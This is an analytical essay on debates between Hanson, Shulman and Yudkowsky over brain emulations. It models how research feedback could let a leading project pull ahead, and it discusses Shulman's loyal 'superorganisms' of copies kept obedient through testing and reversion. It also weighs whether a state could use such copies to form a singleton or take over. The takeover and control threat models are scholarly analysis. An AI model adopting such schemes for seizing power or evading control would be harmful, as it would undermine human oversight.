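Shulman did not choose a formula for e(s). A simple illustrative one is e = k·s^p, where k is a constant and p measures how strongly e rises with s. If the project doubles its stock of knowledge, each computer can run 41% more researchers if p is 1/2, twice as many if p is 1, and four times as many if p is 2.

The time needed to double s is proportional to the stock divided by the workforce, s/(h·e), which equals s^(1−p)/(h·k). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next few look like this:

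| p | Length of successive doublings, in months | What happens to a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | The ratio between leader and follower falls towards 1 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | The leader always has twice the follower's stock |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | The leader's stock becomes infinite after 24 months, a year before the follower's |

When p is below 1, s grows as a power of time. When p is 1/2, it grows as the square of time. If both projects start from nothing, a leader with two years' work then has four times the knowledge of a follower with one. After eleven years' work against the follower's ten, the leader has only 21% more. It is still a year ahead, and the absolute difference has grown, but its proportional advantage keeps shrinking.

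When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the ratio never changes. When p is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Nothing real becomes infinite, so growth would continue until it met some limit missing from the equation. The leader would reach that limit one year before the follower.

Shulman's claim about hardware fails this test. For any function e(s), more hardware speeds up the whole process without changing its shape, because h can be absorbed into the unit of time. A project with ten times the hardware goes through the same stages in a tenth of the time, so if its doublings were getting longer, they still get longer. If p is above 1, even a small computer eventually produces an explosion. Shulman is right that a particular doubling time, such as a month, requires a different function for each value of h, but steady doubling only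 requires p to be 1. Speed still matters a great deal in a race, since a leader with ten times its rival's hardware does twenty years of the rival's work in two.

The amount of hardware also determines when the loop starts to matter, but the equation doesn't show this because it omits the human staff. Suppose a project has 1,000 human researchers and room for 100 emulated ones. Doubling e raises the workforce from 1,100 to 1,200, or by 9%. With room for a million, doubling e nearly doubles the workforce. Shulman makes a similar point in his closing summary, where he says that diminishing returns may consume each improvement while the hardware base is small. But once emulations do nearly all the research, p determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

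Efficiency cannot rise indefinitely either, because an emulation has to use some computing. Suppose efficiency can improve only about a thousandfold, and the leader reaches that limit in ten monthly doublings. A follower with equal hardware that starts a year later is a thousand times less efficient on its first day, but catches up ten months later. In this case the leader has less than two years to turn its efficiency into a more lasting advantage, such as much more hardware or control over its rival's.

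### How well research would pay

Hanson expected the first savings to be easy and later ones hard, which corresponds to a p that starts high and falls. In a later post, *Researcher returns diminish*, he also disputed the model's assumption that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. He writes that wherever anyone has measured the relation, useful progress looks more like the square root of the number of researchers. He adds that formal researchers are a tiny fraction of the workforce, so if progress were proportional to their number, countries that spent more on research should grow much faster, and they do not. The square root is a more serious difficulty than the comparison between countries, which is weak evidence about a secretive project because discoveries made in one country also raise growth in others.

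If progress depends on the square root of h·e, growth accelerates only when p exceeds 2, instead of 1, and ten times the hardware makes progress only 3.2 times as fast. Hanson's correction therefore makes a runaway much less likely, but the first year could still be dangerous because Shulman's jump in the number of researchers is so large. Going from a thousand equally good researchers to a million would make progress about 32 times as fast, so a one-year lead would equal about 32 years of progress at the old pace.

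He discounts speed in a similar way, since most innovation comes from building and using things outside laboratories. This discount seems too large for emulation software. Extra researchers often have to wait for one another's results, whereas one researcher thinking a thousand times faster can use each result as soon as she has it. A project would therefore benefit from running fewer, faster copies on some of its hardware.

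An emulation project would also need some of its hardware for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two necessary conditions for an explosion in AI research. Computing power and researchers must be easy to substitute for each other, and self-improvement must outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Sceptics doubt the first condition because researchers eventually have to test their ideas in experiments that use a lot of computing power. Similarly, to check that a shortcut did not drive an emulation mad, a project would have to run the altered emulation for some time on machines that could otherwise run researchers. Shulman's equation omits these tests and assigns all the hardware to researchers.

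Nobody can measure p for emulations, but researchers have tried to measure something similar for AI software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* distinguishes "foom", in which a given proportional improvement in software produces a larger proportional improvement in what the software then discovers, from "fizzle", in which it produces a smaller one. The boundary is at r = 1, where r is the return to software R&D and plays the same role as p. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1, but they are very uncertain and rely on poor measures of both effort and results.

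*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating, at least for a while, after AI takes over AI research. Forethought ran the paper's simulations with computing power held constant, as in Shulman's model. In these simulations, AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as recently, and might be more than ten times as fast. A thirtyfold speed-up would take a major change of paradigm. These figures are for trained AI systems, and engineers trying to simplify a copied brain might find much less to improve, or much more. Still, the figures suggest that p could well be near the value at which the answer changes.

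### What a year's lead is worth

The table shows how much larger the leader is when both competitors grow along the same curve and neither shares its gains.

| Doubling time | One day ahead | One month ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.01% larger | 0.4% larger | 5% larger |
| 3 months | 0.8% larger | 26% larger | 16 times as large |
| 1 month | 2% larger | Twice as large | 4,096 times as large |

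The bottom row is within the range Hanson forecast in IEEE Spectrum, a doubling every week to every month. He wrote that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would double annually within three years of the first clear sign of change, and might grow a millionfold (twenty doublings) in the two years after that. In those two years, a country a year behind on this curve would go from more than half the leader's size to a thousandth or less.

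A doubling time of a week to a month is shorter than Hanson's multipliers of 60 and 250 imply for an economy that doubles every 15 years. He gave the same range in *Outside View of Singularity*, so it is not an editor's mistake. An earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), probably explains it. Hanson fitted curves to two million years of estimated world output. In the version he preferred, industry has a natural doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy had not yet reached that rate because it was still slowly shifting from farming. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and 250 gives 38 days and 9 days, or roughly a month and a week. The Spectrum article seems to have combined the 15-year doubling time with a range calculated from the 6.3-year one.

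The forecast in the 1998 paper also depends heavily on the choice of curve. The preferred model combines three growth modes, each changing gradually into the next, and gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks if the next jump resembles any of the earlier ones. A second model, which adds four exponential curves together, fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%), but its possible doubling times for the next era are about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. A leader one year ahead would be 19% larger than the follower if the doubling time were four years, and about a million times larger if it were 0.05 years.

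Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900 and predicting how much world output would grow over the next century. The sum of four curves predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred model only 22-fold, while the actual figure was 37-fold. He blamed the miss on the date of the transition, since the estimated doubling time hardly changed when he added the later data. Still, the sum of four curves, which predicted better, allows for a much milder jump. Hanson also admitted that the published article opened "a bit too boldly". It says he expects a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, whereas his last draft had said only that there might be one just as dramatic.

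Some readers did not understand what a monthly doubling would mean. Kling (2008), an economist who doubts that anyone can build an emulation, explained that the world would produce twice as much real stuff every month. He called the necessary productivity gains ridiculously fast by today's standards, but added that those of the last 50 years were ridiculously fast by the standards of 1500. In a comment at Econlib (2016), Elias Hakansson defended the figure by arguing that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and connected real estate to subsist. But chip factories and power stations now take years to build, so monthly doubling requires robots and emulated engineers to speed up construction about as much as they speed up thought.

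Hanson's figure is also a forecast for the whole world, and it doesn't show how the growth would be divided. The most recent work on that question, Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025), reaches a conclusion much like the one from Shulman's equation. It considers economies after AGI, meaning AI that can do almost all human mental work. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth itself accelerates for long enough, the leading country pulls further ahead and could eventually produce more than 99% of world output. Forethought adds that the leader could do this "only if it was trying hard". A leader that traded freely and let its methods spread would help other countries grow too.

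### Who could buy the research

In his first reply to Shulman, Hanson said the post contained a basic economic confusion. He argued that a firm that makes something for less than its selling price earns a profit, which is just wealth, and anyone with wealth can pay for research. An advantage in making emulations therefore need not bring an advantage in making them cheaper. Yudkowsky objected that the leader would use its own emulations as researchers, and that whoever had the cheapest emulations would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost.

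Suppose an emulated engineer uses $10 of computing an hour and customers would pay $100 an hour for her work. If the leader puts her on its own research instead, it gives up that $100, which is the opportunity cost of her time. A rival who hires engineers at the market rate also pays $100, so the leader's research only looks cheaper in its accounts. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its emulations "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage compounds. Hanson replied that, if so, ordinary firms would join huge cooperatives to buy from themselves at wholesale prices. In fact, conglomerates suffer from clumsy internal pricing and usually become more efficient when their owners break them up.

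Hanson's reasoning is right for a firm that can sell as much as it likes at the going price. But the first emulation project would be a monopolist, and it could keep the price at $100 only by limiting how many engineers it rented out. Beyond that limit, running one more copy on a spare computer would cost it only $10 in computing. The leader would therefore get its own researchers at this wholesale price until a second supplier appeared or hardware became so scarce that every researcher displaced a paying customer. The evidence about conglomerates is barely relevant here, because their divisions can usually buy the same inputs from other suppliers.

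Shulman answered Hanson that a firm with sole knowledge of a cheap design would get a vastly higher return on research spending than anyone else. Even a firm that cared only about profit would put off selling, because it could not rely on the law to protect its design, and once the design leaked, competitors would drive the price down. By waiting, it would have a far more valuable product to sell. This is a good reason to wait if rivals are years behind, but if they are weeks behind, the firm would be giving up a fortune to protect a monopoly that is about to end anyway. So a close race gives the leader a reason to sell early, which helps to keep the race close. A government that cared more about power than profit would have less reason to sell early.

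Miller then argued that firm A, with a cheap design, would have no financial advantage over a rival, firm B, that lacked one. Each dollar does more for A, but B can borrow as much as it wants if investors expect it to be profitable in the long run. Shulman replied that lenders must believe that a firm can approach them without the government seizing the technology, and that somebody will enforce their contracts afterwards. He pointed out that a firm that had used a loan to set off an intelligence explosion would repay it only if it chose to. Investors in B would also lose their money if A won outright, so they will lend freely only if they already expect several firms to survive.

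Miller's argument does show that the leader wouldn't win by being richer. But he stipulated that B needs "lots of time and capital", and a loan supplies only the capital. B can use the loan to buy computers and hire human engineers, who think at human speed, but it can hire emulated engineers only if A rents them out. If A does, B's researchers are as fast as A's and the lead hardly compounds. If A refuses, B has to work at human speed until it discovers or steals the design.

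### A lead of one day

On 27 November Yudkowsky considered an extreme case of the loop in "Total Nano Domination", a post about molecular nanotechnology, which is a proposed way of building things atom by atom with machines that could also copy themselves. He was willing to believe that this technology would arrive without giving anyone a sudden advantage. A factory might make 25%, 50% or 99% of its own parts, so countries that shared some of their results would approach full self-copying together. A group with a week's lead in self-copying machines would still have to design the weapons or surveillance it needed to govern anybody.

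He thought emulations would be more dangerous because they would also speed up design. He imagined many states racing to emulate researchers in a world that already had nanotechnology. In his scenario, one team gets emulations sane enough to work a day before the others, whose emulations still suffer seizures and memory faults. Computers built by nanotechnology run the first emulations at 10,000 times human speed, so an hour gives them about a year. They use it to fix some of their own faults and reach 100,000 times human speed. The next hour gives them ten years, in which they reach a million times human speed and start to improve their intelligence. The team could publish its methods instead, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was holding back a trick that made emulations run ten times faster.

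Shulman's equation shows how much this story assumes. Suppose a human team of the same size had already spent ten years on the design, and the emulations add another year of work in their first hour. The stock of knowledge then grows by a tenth. With p at 1, efficiency rises by about 10% in that hour, far short of tenfold, and after a full day of compounding it reaches 11 times its starting level. With p at 1/2 it reaches 2.2 times that level in a day, and with p at 2 it becomes infinite after ten hours. A tenfold gain in the first hour with p at 1 would require an emulated team about 23 times the size of the human one. The first emulation might also be so wasteful that huge savings were easy to find, as Hanson himself expected. A one-day lead could therefore matter a great deal, but only under assumptions much stronger than the existence of emulations.

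The scenario also depends on extremely cheap and fast computers. Yudkowsky granted that if emulation came before nanotechnology, the first accurate emulations might run at a hundredth of human speed and bring no special advantage, unless someone found a spectacular trick for enhancing intelligence. At that speed, a day's lead allows only 14 minutes of thought. Hanson asked whether the scenario needed factories that could double their output in much less than a day. Yudkowsky said it needed only the computers, perhaps a cubic metre of them running on a megawatt of electricity. His one-day lead therefore assumes an extreme surplus of hardware.

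Yudkowsky did not expect this scenario to happen, because he thought that someone would first use such computers to create a dangerous AI by brute force. He meant it to show that races become less stable as competitors bring more of their supply chain and research under their own control. In a second example, a state gets an improvement that makes emulations think 50% faster, fifty minutes before anyone else does. At 10,000 times human speed, fifty minutes is nearly a year for the emulations, and the improvement gives them the equivalent of an extra half-year to find further improvements. Today somebody has to build a factory before an invention can be put to use, which gives competitors time to catch up. Yudkowsky allowed that a local advantage would not build up in this way if each group got most of its research from outside.

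### Dreams of autarky

Hanson responded the same day with extracts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He thought futurists expected far too much autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. They imagine space colonies that need nothing from Earth, although a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier and almost nobody wants one. They also imagine a factory in a box that makes everything, including its own replacement parts, and handles its own waste and quality control. He suggested people still picture their ideal community as the small, largely self-sufficient tribe of our evolutionary past, and have not accepted how much they now depend on strangers.

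Hanson considered the story of a small group taking over the world another such dream. It assumes that progress in one area of technology depends only on advances in that area, which the group can keep making at will, and that great progress there is enough to dominate everything else. He wrote that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, and the trading groups remain far ahead.

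Yudkowsky had given a similar reason why Engelbart's laboratory failed to take over the computer industry. If a firm creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own research speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. An emulation project would be in a much better position than Engelbart, because it could produce most of its software improvements itself. If half of the fall in running costs came from software it wrote and half from chips it bought, doubling the speed of its own research would raise its overall rate of improvement by half. Hanson's first assumption may therefore be nearly true of emulation software for a while. The second is much less likely, because a project with very cheap emulations but no chip plants, power stations or weapons would still need people who had them.

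In the comments, Yudkowsky argued that full automation would loosen these ties. Automating one task in a factory brings little benefit while people do the others, because the factory still has to run at their pace. Once no people are left, it can run at full speed. He expected this to happen gradually. Hanson answered that an automated factory could still buy its parts from other specialised automated factories. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers do most hard calculations on their own general-purpose chips, although sending the work to distant specialised machines would cost very little. Hanson thought this reflected present conditions, and doubted that anyone knew which way future conditions would push.

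In the IEEE Spectrum article, though, he had predicted that fast growth would discourage slow long-distance transport and encourage local production. If the economy doubles every month, a machine that spends a month at sea arrives in an economy twice the size of the one it left, so a nearby supplier can charge much more and still win the order. A single company would still be far from self-sufficient, but a large country with its own chip plants, mines, power stations and arms factories would need foreign suppliers much less. Its lead could compound even if every firm inside it depended on the others.

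## Whether copies of one person would act as one power

Even if the leading project's advantage stopped growing, its owners could have an enormous staff of copies of one person. If such copies reliably acted together, a world with hundreds of emulation companies might contain only a few real powers, or just one. The third premise of the argument from a long gap is that the copies would not act together, because they would come to differ and quarrel as other people do. Shulman and Hanson disagreed about this in 2008 and again a few years later, although they largely agree about how few people the copies would come from.

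### How a few people could fill the labour market

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, who would then have to earn her own living. The lawyer agrees if she thinks such a life would be worth living, and she accepts the next offer for the same reason. As her copies compete for work, the wage for contract law falls to the lowest that any such lawyer will accept. Even if most emulated lawyers refused these terms, a few willing ones would be enough, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could end up as copies of one woman.

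Shulman's guest post of 23 November 2008, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", describes what happens when different templates compete for the same computers. Suppose an hour of computing rents for $10, and in that hour a copy of one programmer does $10 worth of work while a copy of another does $10.20 worth. Investors will make copies of the better programmer until demand for computers pushes the rent up to $10.20. Each copy of the other programmer then loses 20 cents an hour, so her owners stop running her, and the better programmer wins the whole market with a 2% advantage. This doesn't happen to human workers, because a firm that can't hire the best accountant in town has to hire the next best. Hanson agrees about the mechanism and told Gizmodo that small gains in efficiency would cause bigger displacements among emulations.

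Shulman expected better templates to come first from scanning more people, and later from training. An investor who wanted programmers in a new language would train one copy and then duplicate her. The untrained copies, living on subsistence wages, could not afford the thousands of hours of study. Duplicates of each newly trained copy could therefore replace an entire workforce, and most of the profit would go to the investor.

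The example of the two programmers assumes that they do exactly the same job and that employers don't mind relying on copies of one person. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that such copies would think less diversely, which would handicap them in creative trades, although a standardised workforce might more easily build a reputation in a trade like contract law. The number of templates that survive therefore depends on how many jobs need a different sort of person.

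### A thousand clans

In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy run by emulations, Hanson (2016) guesses that most wages would go to the thousand most productive clans, where a clan is all the copies of one original human. Everyone would know the members of each of these clans by a single name, such as John, and the big clans would discriminate against less common ones. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson adds that the most skilled emulations could be as plentiful as any other kind, so highly skilled workers would lose most of the extra pay they get today.

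The distribution of power among a thousand clans would depend on their sizes. If all were the same size, each would earn 0.1% of wages, and a majority would take 501 clans. If their sizes instead followed Zipf's law, as the sizes of cities roughly do, the second clan would be half the size of the first, the third a third of the size, and so on. The largest clan would then earn 13% of wages and the top ten 39%, and a majority would take 24 clans. No clan could outvote the rest alone even then, but a coalition of 24 clans would be much easier to organise than one of 501.

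Hanson expects clans to be quite united. He thinks emulations would trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins, so clans would borrow money together, share legal liability, negotiate wages and act as political blocs. Clans would also try to keep members from arguing or competing with one another. A clan might coach its members through a voice in their heads, using statistics about how similar copies had fared.

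But he also expects members to have strong ties outside the clan. Employers would often copy whole teams together, and these teams would socialise mostly among themselves and quickly develop their own cultures. Since an emulation could take her clan for granted, she would put more effort into identifying with her job and colleagues. Favouritism among clan members at work would be a bigger problem than family nepotism is today, and other emulations would need strong policies to suppress it. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities, and that emulations might try many ways to curb these coalitions.

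The number of important clans might also fall with time. In the book's chapter *Variations*, Hanson expects the top few clans to slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital, because luck would make some clans richer than others and employers would gradually learn which clans were best at which jobs. He expects the emulation era to last only a year or two, so this concentration may not go far. A much longer gap would give it more time.

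### What the losers would do

Shulman thought Hanson's economy had a political problem. He imagined a Google server farm with millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, all expert in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who know the new one, can do the same work for less. The Alices know that Google will soon stop running them. They are close-knit and have the same reason to be afraid, and many other emulations expect to be replaced next. Shulman asked whether the Alices would go quietly or use "politics, violence, and any means necessary" to get the money they needed to survive.

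Shulman argued that the ability to fight depends more on numbers, skill and access to weapons than on legal ownership. The investors would own most of the wealth, but emulations would make up most of the population and might also staff the army. So the investors would lose their property unless they had a reliable way to make emulations obey, even when obedience meant death. Hanson's peaceful economy seemed to need this control, but Shulman concluded that an owner who had it could use an obedient population to create a singleton.

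This is a serious argument, but the Alices may have less to fear than Shulman assumed. According to *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. An Alice who had worked at a thousand times human speed could therefore retire to human speed for a thousandth of the rent, and one month's rent at her old speed would keep her running for 83 years. Millions of Alices would be less dangerous if they faced a dull retirement instead of execution. They would also have to defeat the police and all the clans that benefited from secure property, including the Bobs.

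Control over emulations doesn't automatically lead to a singleton either. If a hundred firms and governments can each make their own emulations obey, each becomes stronger, but none gains an advantage over the others. A leader could use an obedient workforce to conquer the world only if it had some other advantage, such as a long lead or much more hardware. Shulman does show that Hanson cannot assume both that emulations would be too unruly to serve a conqueror and that they would accept eviction peacefully.

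### How to build a superorganism

Two years later, Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would produce obedient groups. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The term comes from biology, where some writers use it for ant or bee colonies.

The first advantage of such a group is that it can always use workers at their best. People work much better when they are rested and interested. A project could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when she was most productive. For each short task, it would start a copy from that moment, let her do the task, and delete her. If the task needed preparation, a copy would first read the background material, and the project would then save her state and start many copies from it. Shulman guessed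 that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson put the saving from such short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, at a factor of two or three, and expected them to do most of the work.

A superorganism could also run experiments in education that nobody could run on humans. It could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, keep the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. Some improvements would work on anyone, but others would work only on copies of the person they were tested on. The larger the share of the second kind, the harder it would be for other clans to catch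 up by imitation.

The same methods could produce loyalty. A project could give copies psychological tests, place them in staged situations and inspect their software directly. Every copy starts with the motives of the saved state, so the project could learn about millions of future workers by testing a few copies, even if the tests ruined those copies.

Copies that start out loyal may not stay loyal, because different experiences may lead them to want different things, a problem called value drift. Shulman proposed that copies agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies from the saved state, which he called reversion. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with such copies, perhaps one for every other resident, and each would be replaced before her values changed. Shulman thought the government could use them to protect a liberal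 constitution or to maintain a permanent tyranny. Several superorganisms might merge into a singleton by watching one another through joint teams of copies.

Finally, the market would favour superorganisms in the same way it evicted the Alices, since less productive copies who refused deletion could no longer afford to run. Loyalty would also protect investment in training. A firm that spends a fortune training an excellent engineer can't recover the money if her copies multiply until their wage falls to the cost of computing. In 1994 Hanson had suggested that some copy families would centralise decisions about copying to keep prices up. Members of a superorganism would limit their copying without needing courts to enforce patents or copyright. A country could outlaw these practices, but Shulman doubted that many would if rivals allowed them and doubled their economies every few weeks.

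The market argument supports less than Shulman needed, though. A customer who buys cheap legal work benefits if the lawyer accepts deletion, but gains nothing if all her copies also agree about politics. Market selection could therefore produce billions of workers who don't mind deletion but have no common aims. Shulman's argument about restraint in copying gives more support, because a clan would gain from sharing an aim, but that aim is only to keep up the price of its labour.

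### Why anyone would accept deletion

Whether a copy would mind being deleted depends partly on what she thinks survival is. Shulman relied on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters is "relation R", rather than personal identity. Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity, with the right kind of cause. Two stages of a mind are connected if direct links join them, such as one stage's memory of what the other did. They are continuous if overlapping chains of strong connections join them, even when few direct links remain. For example, an old man may remember nothing of being six and still be continuous with the boy he was.

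By this standard, a copy deleted in the evening and replaced from that morning's saved state loses very little. Shulman compared it to waking up with no memory of drinking the night before. As evidence that people might think this way, he cited the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman acknowledged that the question concerned a person's only successor, not copies who live side by side.

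The survey is weak evidence about what people would do, because people can easily stay calm about a machine they are only imagining. But to create a superorganism, a project needs only one highly productive person who accepts deletion, and it can test copies of her in realistic conditions to find out whether she does. She also doesn't have to agree with Parfit. Shulman thought that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's work.

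He argued that even selfish people might choose to become less selfish. Suppose a woman cares only about her own future and is about to be copied into two successors. She cares equally about both, so she wants each successor to value the other's interests as much as her own. If she leaves them selfish, each may harm the other for a small gain. She therefore has a reason to accept training that makes them loyal to each other, if such training works.

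### Hanson's objections

In 2008 Hanson doubted that copies would cooperate well enough to form strong cartels. "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" he asked. Twins are a poor comparison because they share only genes and a childhood home, while copies share all their memories up to the moment of copying. The ideologues are a stronger objection to Shulman, because revolutionary parties have often split among people who agreed about nearly everything. Shulman answered that the copies would know how bad unrestrained competition could be, and could settle disputes by voting and forcing the minority to comply.

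In 2011, Hanson replied to the 2010 paper in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He first observed that successful systems share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. An animal's brain is more unified than its family or species, and a firm is more unified than a nation. If shared values were easy to achieve and very useful, he would expect to see them on larger scales.

The cells of the human body are an exception, however. There are tens of trillions of them, and many die when they receive the right chemical signal. They all descend from a single fertilised egg, much as a clan descends from one scan. Each new generation also starts from a single cell, so most changes that accumulate in the body's other cells disappear, much as reversion would erase a copy's change of mind. But body cells normally have no other way to pass on their genes, whereas a disloyal emulation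 might escape to a rival's computers and copy herself there. The analogy therefore works best for copies whose owner controls every machine they can run on.

Hanson also argued that shared values don't guarantee coordinated action. Copies with identical aims may disagree about what to do because they have different information. They may also compete, because much of what people want is for themselves. If only one promotion is available, two copies of an ambitious woman will each want it. Shulman's training in mutual loyalty is meant to prevent such rivalry, but it would not stop honest disagreements about facts.

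Hanson suspected that Shulman thought of values as a small file which a large mind could store unchanged while the rest of it adapted. In a real brain, values may be mixed up with skills and habits. If so, parts of a group that adapt to different circumstances will also come to value different things, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Hanson also expected that making a mind much more loyal would damage something else, such as its mental agility, because evolution and culture have long shaped people to work in loyal teams.

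His best objection is that keeping copies identical would hinder innovation. If each copy lives briefly and is then replaced from the same saved state, her successors don't inherit what she learned on the job. If copies are allowed to adapt to different jobs, there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A single template that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. A superorganism that keeps to a single version would then lose business to clans that let their members change.

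Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could supply most of the benefits more cheaply. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, and the system worked without requiring them to love their competitors. Emulations could do better, because a copy could agree to the terms of her life before it began, including how it would end if she could no longer pay. They would need property rights anyway as protection against theft or enslavement by other clans, and using those rights within a clan would cost little more. But a contract signed before copying helps only if it can be enforced, and the Alices had presumably signed one too.

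Hanson argued that even if more sharing of values were worthwhile, organisations should become only somewhat larger, not as large as the world. He later added to the post that emulated workers in some range of jobs would all be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and conceded that these copies could share values more easily and so coordinate a bit better. He saw no reason for this to produce much more coordination on larger scales.

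That reasoning is sound if organisations grow only because they are efficient, but it doesn't cover an organisation that grows by force. In the scenario Shulman described in 2008, a government that already leads in emulations uses loyal copies as soldiers and researchers. Such a government wouldn't need to persuade the world's clans to share its values.

### A thousand copies for ten years

Suppose a firm makes a thousand copies of a capable woman called Ruth and has each work in a different trade for ten subjective years. One becomes a surgeon, another a patent lawyer, and others design chips, guard prisons or negotiate for trade unions. If they run at a thousand times human speed, the ten years take less than four calendar days.

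Without reversion, the thousand Ruths accumulate 10,000 years of varied experience. Each becomes an expert with her own colleagues, reputation and enemies. They remember the same childhood and can probably guess one another's reactions better than any siblings could. But the union negotiator and the lawyer who represents employers have opposing interests, and each has spent a decade among people who share her side's view. The Ruths might lend one another money or vote for the same candidate, but they seem very unlikely to all obey an order to seize power. They closely resemble a clan in *The Age of Em*.

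Now suppose the firm reverts every copy to the original Ruth at the end of each working day. If each copy independently has a 2% chance per year of turning against the group, about 183 of the thousand will have turned after ten years without reversion. With daily reversion, one copy turns about every 18 days and is reverted that evening. The group remains loyal, but it contains no surgeons or patent lawyers, because nobody can learn those trades in a day.

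Shulman's paper allows for a compromise that Hanson's objection about a single version doesn't fully address. The firm could train one Ruth as a surgeon for several years, test her loyalty, save her, and run all its surgeons as short-lived copies of that state. It would do the same for each trade, producing a thousand specialists whose values had drifted only during training. Their knowledge would eventually go out of date, and each round of retraining would bring more drift. High speed helps, because ten years of a surgeon's working life fit into four calendar days, during which medicine might change very little. It would help less in fields such as software, where fast emulations would also be making the discoveries. The arrangement suits routine work best, and would probably suit soldiers, guards and inspectors better than researchers.

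But reversion creates a new danger. The estimate of one disloyal copy every 18 days assumed that copies turn independently, but a thousand copies started from the same state have the same weaknesses. If a bribe or an argument would win over one Ruth at nine in the morning, it would probably win over all of them, and work again the next day. An enemy who stole a copy could try thousands of approaches in private until one succeeded. So a superorganism would suffer few individual betrayals but might be vulnerable to a sudden collective one. Its owners could reduce the risk by mixing several templates, but they would lose some of the unity that made one template attractive.

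The experiment also shows that "the Ruths" might not be the group that gains power. Reverted copies are loyal to whatever the saved state is loyal to, and somebody else decides which state to save. If France and Japan both employ Ruths, each country can start from a version that has passed its own tests, and the two groups may be ready to fight each other. Power would then belong to whoever controlled the archive of saved states and the computers that ran them. That could be a clan, but it is more likely to be a firm or government that can control physical access to the data centre.

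### What human minds would have to be like

Shulman's superorganisms would work if some highly capable people really accepted deletion when it came, and if tests on a few copies predicted how millions would behave under orders the tests hadn't covered. A project would also have to be able to train a copy as a surgeon or a general without changing her loyalties. Most importantly, the person copied would have to have aims outside herself, such as serving a country or a cause. If she merely didn't mind dying, her copies would be cheap workers, but their owner would have no reason to expect their support in a crisis.

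Hanson would be right if people's values changed whenever their work changed them, because a project could then preserve loyalty only by giving up valuable experience. His case would be stronger if the most important jobs, including leadership and research, depended on long experience that nobody could capture in a saved state. He also needs most emulations to honor contracts even when they would lose by doing so, or at least to fear the police enough to comply.

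Evidence from human beings gives some support to both views. People in the same profession often come to share its outlook, which suggests that experience changes values along with skills. Yet armies turn strangers into loyal soldiers within months, using much cruder methods than copying and testing. Loyal copies therefore seem most plausible in jobs that are short, repetitive and closely supervised, including much of the work of guarding and watching other people. A clan spread over many employers and countries would have little of that supervision and would probably break up into factions. The third premise is thus fairly safe for clans, but much less safe for a single state or firm that owns both the template and the hardware.

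Nobody can settle the matter before emulations exist. Once they do, the leading project could run Ruth's ten years in under four days, with and without reversion, to find out how loyal its copies stayed. It could do this before any rival had a working emulation to test.

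## Whether states and firms would race to win outright

A government that had tested its copies and found them loyal could rent them out, guard its borders with them, or try to disarm every other country before another country disarmed it. The fourth premise of the argument from a long gap is that rivals would settle for trade, deterrence or agreement. Hanson defended a similar premise in "Total Tech Wars", a post of 29 November 2008 that replied to both Shulman and Yudkowsky.

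### How a technology becomes a war

Any new technology makes some people richer than others and leaves some worse off, so people can always describe it as a contest, and Hanson pointed out that they can describe any contest as a total war. A group that sees a contest this way believes that its opponents will accept only complete victory and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. It therefore refuses to cooperate, tolerates little luxury or dissent at home, and spends everything on growing and fighting. The fighting may start much later, because the best strategy is sometimes to grow quietly and buy weapons only for the final attack. A country following that strategy looks much like one that is simply investing.

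Hanson wrote that a total war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists", and that anyone with enough reason to think powerful rivals saw things this way might have to do the same. He considered emulation the largest of the technological disruptions he foresaw as more likely than not. A disruption that large makes the outcome of any existing rivalry less certain, which gives hope to whoever is behind and frightens whoever is ahead.

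But he did not think emulation itself required a war. In an earlier comment he had compared it to any other technology that displaces competitors by lowering costs, and contrasted it with nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war. Firms and nations would adopt emulations because it was profitable. Anyone who expected a total war, he argued, had to explain why this technology was different or claim that all big technologies produce one.

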